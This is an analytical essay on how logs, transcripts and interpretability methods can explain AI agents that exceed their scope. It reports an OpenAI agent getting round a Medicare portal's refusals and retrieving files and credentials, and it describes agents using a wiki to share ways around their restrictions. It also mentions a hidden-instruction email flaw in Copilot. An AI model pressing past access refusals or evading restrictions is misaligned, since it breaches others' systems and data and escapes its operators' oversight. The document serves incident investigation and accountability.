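# What logs and interpretability can explain about AI agents that gather information and exceed their scope

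## What an agent's record contains and what would count as an explanation

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Most of its actions are tool calls, which are requests to run a search, open a file, execute a command or query another system. Firms use agents to write software, search internal documents and place orders, and the person who set the task may see little of what the agent does before it returns an answer.

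A task's scope is the actions and information that the agent's instructions and permissions allow. In 2026 several agents exceeded their scope, and their operators (the people or organizations that run them and are responsible for them) had to work out what had happened. Much of the evidence for such an inquiry is in the logs kept by the agent's software and the systems it contacts, and in the transcript of the run, which contains the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The rest is in the model's internal computation, which usually only the developer that trained the model can examine.

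*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves "interpretability" for understanding a model's internal mechanisms and "explainability" for giving users reasons they can follow. Explainability doesn't guarantee interpretability, because a fluent reason may satisfy the user and still misdescribe the model's computation.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software around the model assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

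A model's context is everything it receives as input at one step. In Codex, much of the context comes before the user's message: a system message that OpenAI's server controls, definitions of the available tools, general instructions, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the customer, and a note of the current folder. Part of the agent's scope is therefore given to the model as text. Another part is enforced by a sandbox, software that blocks forbidden operations regardless of what the model writes. Codex's sandbox covers only its own command tool, and Bolin notes that tools from other sources must enforce their own limits. An agent can therefore violate its instructions without being blocked by software.

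The same loop in symbols: let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed and that define the model. At step $t$ the model receives the context $c_t$, and the software samples an action

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid c_t).$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives a probability to every possible action in that context. An "action" here includes any reasoning text the model writes as well as the tool call that follows it. The environment (a file server, a website, a database) returns a result $o_t$, which joins the context for the next step. Write $h_t$ for the history of the run, that is, the opening instructions and every earlier action and result. The probability of a whole run $\tau$ of $T$ steps is then a product of two terms per step, one for the model and one for the environment $E$:

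$$P(\tau \mid c_1) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\; p_E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

This is standard theory. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) uses the same set-up, in which a policy and an environment together fix the distribution over runs. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026), a mathematical paper on environments that an agent only partly sees, uses the product to learn about an unknown environment while the policy stays fixed, so its $\theta$ describes the environment, not a model. Both uses depend on the two terms being separate, as they are when a file server returns the same file for the same request, whichever model wrote the request.

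The context $c_t$ and the history $h_t$ are the same until the software shortens the context. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, for example, the software replaces it with a smaller list of items, and the model no longer works from the full log.

An action's causes can lie in different terms of the formula. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a case from May 2025 in which xAI changed the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok, and Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. This cause lies in the context and requires no change in the weights. If a folder that should have been locked opens on request, part of the cause lies in the environment's term. If another model would have acted differently in the same context, the difference lies in $\theta$. Training produced $\theta$ but is not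 itself a term in the product.

An agent's actions also depend partly on chance, because the software samples each one. Suppose a model has a 3% probability of opening a certain file in a certain context. If it opens the file, the transcript may look just like one from a model with a 97% probability of doing so. Telling the two apart would require sampling that step many times.

Ezell and colleagues sort causes somewhat differently, using a scheme modelled on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. "System factors" include training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the software around the model. "Contextual factors" include the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. "Cognitive errors" are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or execute, and the term does not imply a human-like mental state. The developer's instructions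 count as a system factor even though they are part of $c_t$. This placement is sensible because the scheme is meant to identify who can fix the problem.

### Five questions inside one

People who ask "why did it do that?" may want any of the following:

1. What information entered the context?
2. Which part of that information influenced the action?
3. What was the action for?
4. Did the model represent the action as out of scope?
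5. Why did training leave the model disposed to act this way?

A list of what $c_t$ contains shows what entered the model's context. Showing that one item influenced an action $a$ requires comparing $\pi_\theta(a \mid c_t)$ with the probability of the same action when that item is altered. A claim about the agent's purpose must yield a prediction, such as that the agent would have stopped searching once it found what it was looking for. Claiming that the model represented an action as out of scope means claiming that its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a context, differed in some way that tracks whether the action is permitted. An explanation based on training must identify the data or feedback without which the disposition would be weaker or absent.

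An invented run shows how much an agent's record differs from an explanation of its behavior. A buyer at a manufacturing firm asks an agent what the firm pays a supplier, Harrow Valves, for one part. The agent's instructions are to use the purchasing folders, but its account has access to the whole shared drive.

1. The agent searches the drive for the supplier's name and gets three files: a contract, an invoice, and a spreadsheet in a folder named Payroll.
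2. It opens the contract, which lacks its price schedule.
3. It opens the invoice, a scan from which the software extracts no text.
4. It writes that the remaining file may hold current rates, and lists the contents of the Payroll folder.
5. It opens the spreadsheet, which holds the salaries of 240 employees and a line for a technician on loan from Harrow Valves.
6. It searches again by part number and finds a price list in the purchasing archive: 14.20 euros.
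7. It gives the buyer the price and names the price list as its source.

The file server's log records the account, path and time of each access. It shows that the spreadsheet left the server, but not that the 240 salaries reached the model, because the agent's software may pass on only the first lines of a long file. Ezell and colleagues mention a similar gap, in which a coding agent fails to fix a bug because it never receives all the error messages. The results that the software appended to the context show what the model received. The final answer names only the price list, so a reader could not tell from it that a payroll file was involved.

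It is harder to establish what led the agent to open the spreadsheet. The search hit, the missing price schedule and the unreadable invoice all come before step 5, and any of them may have mattered. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, with a web-browsing agent built on a small open model. They gave the agent a list of possible actions at each web page, and in their analysis added random noise to the list to test whether the agent's choice depended on it. It did when the list was the only source of the value the agent needed. But in about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and recovered the value from its history of actions. So an investigator who deletes the search hit and sees no change in behaviour has not shown that the hit was irrelevant, because the same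 pointer may have remained elsewhere in the context.

The transcript's direct evidence of purpose is the agent's sentence at step 4, which says that the file may hold current rates. The later search by part number is consistent with that purpose, since the agent kept looking for a price after it had the salaries. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) separates what the agent itself surfaced during a run, such as reflections and tool inputs, from what the environment returned. The price of 14.20 is supported by evidence from the environment, while the purpose is inferred from the model's own text and how well its actions fit that text. Ezell and colleagues write that written reasoning can be evidence about all three of their kinds of cause, but that it does not always match the reasoning that produced the action.

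Investigators first need to establish whether the payroll folder was out of bounds. The instruction "Use the purchasing folders" may prohibit using the rest of the drive or only suggest where to look. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a record can preserve every edit to a set of files without identifying why a shared file fell within scope. To find out whether the payroll folder was off limits, investigators would have to consult the firm's policy and whoever wrote the instruction.

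The record does not show whether the model registered a limit. The instruction and the folder's name were both in the context at step 5, so the model had the information it needed to recognise a problem. Its reasoning text does not mention the limit, but that could be because the model never registered it or because the model registered it and went ahead. Researchers try to distinguish such cases with probes, small classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations, but neither the file server nor the agent's software ordinarily records activations.

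The seven steps don't explain the disposition itself. An investigator would need many runs, earlier versions of the model and its training records to do that, and even these may not be enough. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it overly flattering. The company had all the existing records, but according to Ezell and colleagues it could offer only the hypothesis that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the problem.

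### Information in the weights and information from the run

Suppose the agent had not taken step 6 but had still answered "14.20 euros". No log would contain a file access to account for the figure. The model might have guessed it or learned it from a public catalogue in its training data. Models do reproduce training data. Ezell and colleagues cite the New York Times's discovery that an OpenAI model could repeat many of the newspaper's articles, on which OpenAI had trained it.

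An agent retrieves information during a run at a definite step, through a tool call that could be logged. Information stored in the weights was learned during training, and using it leaves no log entry of its own. A single decision can draw on both. In the invented run, an inventory of the context would include the word "Payroll", which came from a search result, but not the knowledge that payroll files hold salaries, which came from the weights.

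Some agents also keep notes between runs, in a database or a file. The agent retrieves information from these notes, though to a user it can look like something the model already knows. A log can capture this retrieval if the software records what the agent read and when, but often it does not. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) criticize current tools for not showing which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored.

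### Who can see what

How many of the five questions a person can answer depends on where that person stands. The usual position is roughly this:

| | Log of the system contacted | Tool calls and results | Full reasoning text | Weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer using the model over an API | only for its own systems | yes | often only a summary | no |
| Developer of the model | no | while it retains the data | while it retains the data | yes |
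| Outside investigator | on request | on request, perhaps redacted | on request | by special arrangement |
| Owner of the system contacted | yes | no | no | no |

Raza and colleagues list end users, developers, auditors, regulators and third parties as audiences for transparency, and they group operators with developers. This grouping obscures a large difference in what the two can examine after an incident. The operator is often a customer whose software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers through an interface called an API, and who has never had access to the weights. A customer who runs a model with published weights can examine its activations, as Aghzal and colleagues did, but usually doesn't have the training records.

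According to Bolin's description, the customer's own software runs the tool calls, so it can keep a complete list of them. OpenAI returns the reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block. The software sends the block back with the next request, and OpenAI's server can decrypt it. When the conversation grows too long, the shortened version also contains an encrypted item that the customer cannot read. Some customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. To recover the reasoning after an incident, such a customer would presumably have to supply the encrypted blocks from its own logs, and OpenAI would have to supply the key. If the customer has kept no copy of the blocks, the reasoning cannot be recovered.

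Developers also have incomplete records. Ezell and colleagues reported in August 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. If an incident is discovered more than 30 days after it happens, the developer may therefore have no transcript of it. Developers usually do not know how a customer's file permissions were set up, or what a buyer's manager had approved by email.

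Full records can let an outside investigator distinguish between explanations that public information leaves open. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that allowed instructions hidden in an email to make it disclose private data. Ezell and colleagues tried to classify the causes from public sources but could not determine how the model had failed. It may have failed to tell the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To investigate further, they would need the activity logs, the reasoning traces and the documentation of Copilot's defences. They recommend that developers keep such material and, for severe incidents, let investigators work with the same version of the model under secure conditions.

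The owner of the contacted system has the least information about the agent. In the payroll case the owner is the firm itself, but it could be a stranger whose website the agent queried, and the stranger's log would show the agent's requests but not its task. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found several agent systems that kept detailed technical traces but no equivalent record for the person whose account or work the agent had changed. It also warns against storing everything, since detailed logs can expose private files and credentials to developers and auditors who don't need them. A full transcript of the invented payroll run, for example, would contain any salary data the software passed to the model.

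### Single outputs or whole runs

Most interpretability methods were developed to explain single predictions. *From Features to Actions* (2026) contrasts explaining a fixed mapping $y = f(x)$, from one input to one output, with explaining an agent, which produces a sequence of states, actions and observations. An agent's success or failure is a property of the whole sequence. Several papers in 2026 therefore concluded that interpretability should study the whole system over the whole run.

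Zhu and colleagues make this argument in the most detail. A mistake in reading the input at step $t$ may narrow the reasoning at $t+2$, lead to the wrong tool at $t+4$ and become visible as a failure only at $t+7$. An accurate explanation of the action at $t+7$ can therefore miss the original mistake. Explanations of separate components also don't combine into a single account, because one method highlights pixels, another weights words, and a log lists actions. When a system runs many users' requests at once, investigators may not know which request an explanation belongs to.

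They also criticize SHAP, a popular method that scores each part of an input by averaging what it adds across all possible combinations of the other parts. When SHAP is applied to an agent's components, most of those combinations make no sense, since a planner can't plan without anything to read. The arithmetic supports their criticism, because if a system of four components succeeds only when all four work, SHAP gives each exactly a quarter of the credit, regardless of which is prone to fail. The objection applies less to scoring the documents in a context, because a run with one document left out still makes sense.

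Much the same group, mostly at the Vector Institute in Toronto, turned the argument into a proposal at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. *Position*, by Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, sets out a framework called ATLIS, with five layers of interpretability across five stages of deployment. Lightweight monitoring of behaviour runs all the time, and more intensive analysis, including of the model's internals, starts when the monitoring flags something. Their example is a clinical system whose referrals to palliative care begin to diverge. Monitoring detects the drift, deeper analysis traces it to the way the system weighted its memory and to a hand-off between components, and a clinician receives an alert. The example illustrates the design but does not show that the deeper analysis would find the cause.

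In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues dispute that step. They accept that behavioural evidence is necessary, but argue that it can show that an agent fails, and when, but not why at the level of internal computation. A rare failure may never appear in testing, whereas someone who knew the mechanism could watch for it directly. They share the other camp's doubts about existing tools. The same computation inside a model can lead to a good or bad outcome depending on the state of a web page, and methods that look only inside the model cannot represent that dependence.

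In an experiment by Aghzal and colleagues, a web agent chose 2,071 actions over 300 browsing episodes, and 32.6% of them named a page element that was not on the list it had received. A probe on the activations predicted these errors before the model had written a word, with an AUC of 0.80 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Steering, which shifts the activations along a chosen direction, corrected up to 85% of the errors but spoiled 7% of the valid actions. Both the prediction and the correction became much weaker when the researchers changed the layout of the list but not the task. They conclude that their tools could detect and alter the decision without explaining how the model made it. They studied only one small model and one kind of error, and naming a button that does not exist is very different from opening a forbidden folder. Still, the result shows that access to a model's weights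 is not enough to explain its decisions.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats evidence about internal computation as a complement to operational logs and policy records, not a replacement for them. In the payroll run, for example, a good trace of the whole system leads back from the open spreadsheet to the first search, and from there to an account that could read far more than the task required. The firm can fix that access the same afternoon. But the trace doesn't explain why the model opened the file instead of asking the buyer, even though the instruction about purchasing folders was in its context. That question is about the model's distribution over possible actions at that step, $\pi_\theta(a_5 \mid c_5)$, and the firm's logs contain only one sample from it.

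## The Medicare portal: establishing what information an agent took

In the invented payroll run, one firm holds both the file server's log and the agent's transcript. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government statistics website in June 2026, OpenAI had the records of the run, while Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, had the server. The public has learned about the incident from an email, press statements, a parliamentary hearing and a bundle of government papers, which don't agree on what the agent took.

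### From a research question to a parliamentary inquiry

OpenAI both developed and operated the agent in this case. Its fullest account of the run is *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), a post of 28 September that IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length. The company was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI trains its models to find and interpret public information by giving them research questions like those users ask. One of these questions concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities.

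According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from the government papers, the agent first looked for the figure in non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, but failed to get in. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got round the refusals and reached files that the portal does not offer the public. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco, the date that most accounts give.

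Government systems failed to detect the entry, and OpenAI did not notice it at the time. After another group of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began to review its earlier training and evaluation runs. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare incident internally. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August, possibly because of time zones.) The review covered "billions" of runs, far too many for people to read, so software must have done most of the first sorting.

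OpenAI told Services Australia about the entry on 10 September, 83 days after it happened and about four weeks after documenting it. It sent an email at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff check that inbox once a day, and they found the message on the afternoon of 11 September. By 15 September they had confirmed the flaw and told the national cyber security centre. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September.

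On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney and apologised. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he explained the choice of inbox by saying staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach technical counterparts. He said the company now monitored training runs in real time, which had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to a further intrusion within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he concluded it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also said the retrospective review would go back to November 2025.

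The government had meanwhile set up a taskforce to examine how it handles such incidents, and had begun a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency. It wanted to know which other systems the agent had affected, why the government's own systems had missed the entry, and whether anyone had committed an offence. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. They include the email of 10 September, so readers can compare OpenAI's first account with its later ones.

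### What the agent read, listed and wrote

In the email, OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The team said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, that it deleted data, or that it established ongoing access.

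Two weeks later, when Albanese went public, a company spokesperson gave Information Age a shorter list, saying the information accessed "included" aggregate health statistics and internal file names. "Included" doesn't rule out other items, so the statement doesn't contradict the email, but anyone who read only the statement would not have learned of the program files, the settings or the test file.

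In its post of 28 September, OpenAI added that the model had run commands, written files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. It had also looked through source code and technical information about the system. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) lists the same items.

The government's account was less detailed, with Albanese speaking of public and non-public files. Services Australia added that the agent had written files to an internal server, according to RTVI's *«Не принял отказ»*, a Russian report that draws partly on the Australian broadcaster ABC. Some of the statistics in the portal were not yet public in June. The authorities didn't consider them especially sensitive and have since published them.

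| | OpenAI's email, 10 September | OpenAI's press statement, 24 September | OpenAI's post, 28 September | Ministers and Services Australia, 24 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read or retrieved | portions of program files and settings | aggregate statistics | internal files, source code, system information, aggregate statistics | public and non-public files |
| Listed | a list of files | internal file names | no separate item | no separate item |
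| Written | one small test file | no mention | "files" | files on an internal server |
| Credentials | no evidence of access | no mention | retrieved | no mention |
| Patient records | no evidence of access | no evidence of access | no evidence of access | the portal holds none |

Most of the differences are minor, and "program files" and "source code" may well mean the same thing. But the entries on credentials conflict. As of 10 September, OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed any, but on 28 September it said that the model had retrieved some. The reviewers may have found new material in those 18 days, or they may have already known what the model had read and only later recognised part of it as credentials, since settings files often contain passwords or keys. The reports of the post do not explain the change, and they do not state what the credentials gave access to or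 whether the agent tried to use them.

The account of visits by OpenAI's models to three other agencies' websites changed in a similar way. On 24 September Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called those visits entirely normal. Four days later OpenAI wrote that its agents had tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare. It said they had also used an exposed access key they found at the Victorian health department, and had received configuration data and operational logs through a public tool at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Someone who sees only requests arriving through a public tool could reasonably take them for ordinary use.

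### The transcript and the server's log

OpenAI and the government usually didn't name the evidence behind their statements, and none of the statements compared here quotes a server log. We can still work out which record could have supported which claim.

Only OpenAI could have known the agent's task, because a request for a file would not show that the sender wanted a figure on skin medicines. Establishing the order of events also depends on OpenAI's records. The agent went from the Institute of Health and Welfare's site to the Medicare portal, and each site would have logged only the requests it received. Investigators could combine the two logs afterwards, but only if they already knew that the visits were connected.

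The government has to establish what the portal contains. Marles said that it held only aggregated data and no individual claims, payments, bank details or medical histories. His statement is based on an inventory of the system, so it doesn't depend on what the agent did. The government also had to establish whether the wider network was compromised. Cyprus Mail reported that Albanese said it was not, based on the evidence then available.

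Both organisations could have known about the written files, but their agreement may not be independent confirmation, because OpenAI's email mentioned a test file two weeks before Services Australia spoke of files on its server. The agency may have found the files in its own logs or on the disk, or it may have repeated what OpenAI had told it. According to the timeline, its security staff validated the flaw on 14 and 15 September. That work shows that someone could get in, but it doesn't establish what this agent did.

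OpenAI could not settle everything from the transcript. It acknowledged that it was unclear to what extent the Victorian data should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's access policies. A transcript contains the file the agent retrieved, but not the rule on who may read it. It also doesn't show whether a password still worked, whether a file the agent wrote is still on the server, or whether somebody else had used the same flaw earlier.

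Services Australia could not tell from its server how much of each file reached the model. As in the payroll run, the agent's software may have passed on only part of it. "Accessed" and "retrieved" can mean that a file left the server, that the agent's software received it, or that its text entered the model's context. OpenAI did not define the words in the passages the press has quoted. A copy left the server in all three cases, so the difference hardly matters to someone whose password was in the file. But it does affect how we explain the agent's next step, because the model can only have acted on what was in its context.

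Investigators would match the two records by time, request and file. A file that appeared only in the server's log would point to a gap in OpenAI's records or to another visitor. If the transcript showed a file that the server's log did not, the server had not recorded everything. The delay made this comparison harder, because many systems keep logs for less than twelve weeks. If this server did, the entries for 19 June had been deleted before anyone in Canberra read the email.

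### What "found no evidence" is worth

OpenAI used the phrase in the email, the press statement and the post. It describes the outcome of a search, so how much it should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to find what it was looking for if it was there.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $H$ be the claim that the agent accessed a certain kind of information, $p$ the probability of $H$ before the review, and $d$ the chance that the review would detect the access if it had taken place. Assume also that the review never reports access that did not happen. After a clean review the probability is

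$$P(H \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that, before any review, there is a 10% chance that the agent accessed the information, and that a review would catch 90% of the cases where it did. Out of 1,000 incidents, the agent accessed the information in 100. The review catches 90 of these, misses 10, and correctly finds nothing in the other 900. So 10 of the 910 clean reviews are wrong, or about 1.1%. If the review would catch only half the cases, it misses 50, and 50 of the 950 clean reviews are wrong, or about 5.3%. An email reporting a clean review would read the same in both situations, but the chance that the agent accessed the information is almost five times as high in the second.

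The detection rate $d$ depends on whether the transcript contains the full results of each tool call and whether the software or person reading it recognises what is there. A search for words such as "patient" will not find a key in a settings file. A reviewer can estimate $d$ by planting known cases among the records and counting how many the review finds. OpenAI gave no such estimate in the published text of the email, so the reader has to guess $d$.

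The prior matters as much, and one sentence of the email covered three kinds of information with very different priors. The agent was unlikely to have taken patient records because, according to the government, the portal didn't hold any. If the prior is 1%, the probability falls to 0.5% when even the review that catches half of all cases finds nothing. An agent that has been reading program files and settings is much more likely to have taken credentials. If that prior is 50%, the probability is still 9.1% after the better review finds nothing, and 33% after the weaker one. OpenAI's account changed on credentials.

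A review can also be reliable for the records it covers but miss much of the relevant use. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, told the October hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised interaction with Australian government systems. That evidence covers only stored transcripts, and Orr said he could not speak for what customers might have done with Anthropic's models, citing "zero data retention". If a search catches 90% of cases in stored transcripts, but half of all relevant use leaves no transcript, it catches 45% of cases overall. Finding nothing would then lower a 10% prior probability of unauthorised interaction only to 5.8%.

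The number of cases a review finds is a minimum. OpenAI named four Australian agencies in its post, and by 10 October it had given notice of a sixth Australian government site. Even a good filter will miss some cases among billions of runs. For example, if there were two billion runs and one in ten million exceeded its scope, a filter that catches 90% of those cases would find 180 and miss 20.

"Found no evidence" is still more accurate than a flat denial. IT-Online's reproduction of the post contains both, stating that the model did not access individual patient or client records and also that the review to date had found no evidence that it did. The second statement could still be true if such access were discovered later. It would be more useful if it also specified which records the reviewers searched, what they searched for and how often their method finds a known case.

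### Looking for an answer

To explain the agent's conduct, OpenAI said that its models had been trying to look up answers and had taken actions the company did not intend. In the post, the company added that the agent went through the source code and system information to find the figure it had been looking for.

That answers the third of the five questions, what the action was for. The explanation is plausible, because the agent had been asked about medical spending and went to places that hold data on it. It also sets the incident apart from theft or sabotage, and Albanese did not dispute it. If it is correct, the agent would have stopped searching the server once it had the figure. OpenAI has the record of the run and could check this. The published accounts do not cover whether the agent ever found the figure or what it did next.

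On the second question, what influenced the action, OpenAI said only that the model "had difficulty obtaining that information". This makes the refusals part of the cause, since without them the agent would have had no reason to look for another way in. But an agent that is refused can also report that the figure is unavailable, give an estimate, or ask. The agent's purpose is equally consistent with all of these responses, so it can't explain why the agent chose to keep trying.

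Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". This loose description assumes that the model took the server's refusal as a prohibition, which nobody has shown. A refusal reaches the model as text in its context, and servers send such text for many reasons, such as a moved page, a malformed request or a visitor's lack of permission. The fourth question is whether the model processed the refusal as a prohibition or as a fault to work around, and OpenAI's statement of purpose does not address it.

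The first thing to check would be the agent's reasoning text after each refusal. OpenAI could also run the model many times from the same point and count how often it stops, which no one without the weights can do. The count would show whether the model usually responds as it did in the June run or rarely does. The "billions" of runs in the review don't show this, because in most of them the agent presumably never met a refusal on a question it could not otherwise answer. The reported text of OpenAI's email, press statement and post includes no such result and no other explanation of why the agent did not stop.

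It is unclear what limit the model had been given. OpenAI wrote that its models are "supposed to" answer from published statistics, which may refer to an instruction in the context or only to what the task's designers intended. Kwon told the committee that the models had accessed the sites in ways they "were not directed to". That does not establish the charge that the model acted without permission, because agents do many things that nobody directed them to do.

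The fifth question is about training, and the known facts suggest a hypothesis. If OpenAI rewarded the model for correct answers to hard research questions regardless of how it got them, training would favour every kind of persistence. OpenAI has not published how it scored these runs. The missing safeguards might have stopped the action, but their absence does not explain why the model attempted it.

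### A reconstruction from outside

In the same months, outside researchers had far less to work with when they studied DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in ten years before AI agents began posting there in May 2026. A moderator deleted many of the pages in June. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt them from the edit history, some 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had been working on timed lookup tasks, and they used the wiki to share answers, sources and ways around their restrictions.

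The researchers had no records of the agents' reasoning and had to infer whose agents they were. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which has many customers. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. The best clue was that visitors from OpenAI's network began to browse the site on 21 June and the editing stopped the next day. The researchers took this as evidence that staff had probably found the agents and shut them down.

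OpenAI confirmed the episode, though only after Reuters had reported it, so the researchers were right that the agents were OpenAI's. The posts are also good evidence of the agents' purpose, because the agents wrote them for one another to use. The posts can't show which tip led a given agent to act, or whether that agent registered that the wiki was off limits.

OpenAI responded that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, as a research question to report in publications. It promised a framework for disclosing such cases, but did not say when it had learned of the wiki. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company, but would not say when.

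## The EU's record-keeping rules and a common format for agent logs

Investigators of the Medicare entry and the wiki posts had to rely on whatever records OpenAI, Services Australia and the wiki's software had kept. The European Union's AI Act will require some such records, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act does not prescribe a technical format. Software makers are developing one separately through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what programs do. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out much of what an agent reads.

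### Who must keep logs

Two groups of systems count as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I concerns AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that sorts job applications would normally fall under Annex III. The purchasing agent in the payroll example falls under neither annex, even though it may have read employees' salaries, because the classification depends on a system's intended purpose rather than what it accesses.

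The Act divides the duties between a "provider" and a "deployer". The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A software firm that builds a recruitment agent on OpenAI's model is therefore the provider of that agent, although OpenAI trained the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the employer. (The Act's own term "operator" covers both, along with importers and distributors.)

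The European Commission's *Article 12* sets a design requirement that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring during use. The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Providers of other systems must decide for themselves which events are relevant, and one could plausibly log every tool call but not the text it returned. Article 12 also doesn't mention protecting logs from alteration, which matters if an agent can write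 to its own logs.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each use of the model so as to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. Such a log records the inputs that came before the behaviour, but not which of them caused it.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to each keep logs "to the extent such logs are under their control" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act). They must do so for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The condition about control matters for agents because the customer's software often holds the list of tool calls while the model's developer holds the reasoning text. Article 21 lets an authority demand access to the provider's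 logs, but only those the provider controls. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an authority that investigates late may find a description of how the logging worked but no logs.

### The right to an explanation

*Article 86* (European Commission) entitles some people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision-making procedure, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision about someone, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant might learn, for example, that an agent ranked the applications and a manager read only the top ten.

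Article 86 does not mention the model's internal computation, which a deployer using a model over an API could not examine anyway. BEUC (2026), the European consumer federation, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. An applicant who suspects that the agent read somebody else's file would need the employer to check a log, so the right may depend on what the provider chose to record. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right will probably have limited practical effect, partly because the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, already contains an equivalent one. Article 86 also covers only decisions, so the 240 employees in the payroll spreadsheet could not invoke it, because nobody decided anything about them.

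### Start dates and research

The logging duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

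Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the new dates do not apply to it. The right has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But lawmakers postponed most of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system meets the definition before December 2027, so nobody can use the right until then.

The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but this second exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent in training that searches the live internet is hard to classify, because it acts on other people's servers while its developer may regard the run as laboratory work. Even if such a run counted as real-world testing, Article 12 would apply only if the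 system were high-risk.

### An agent run as a set of spans

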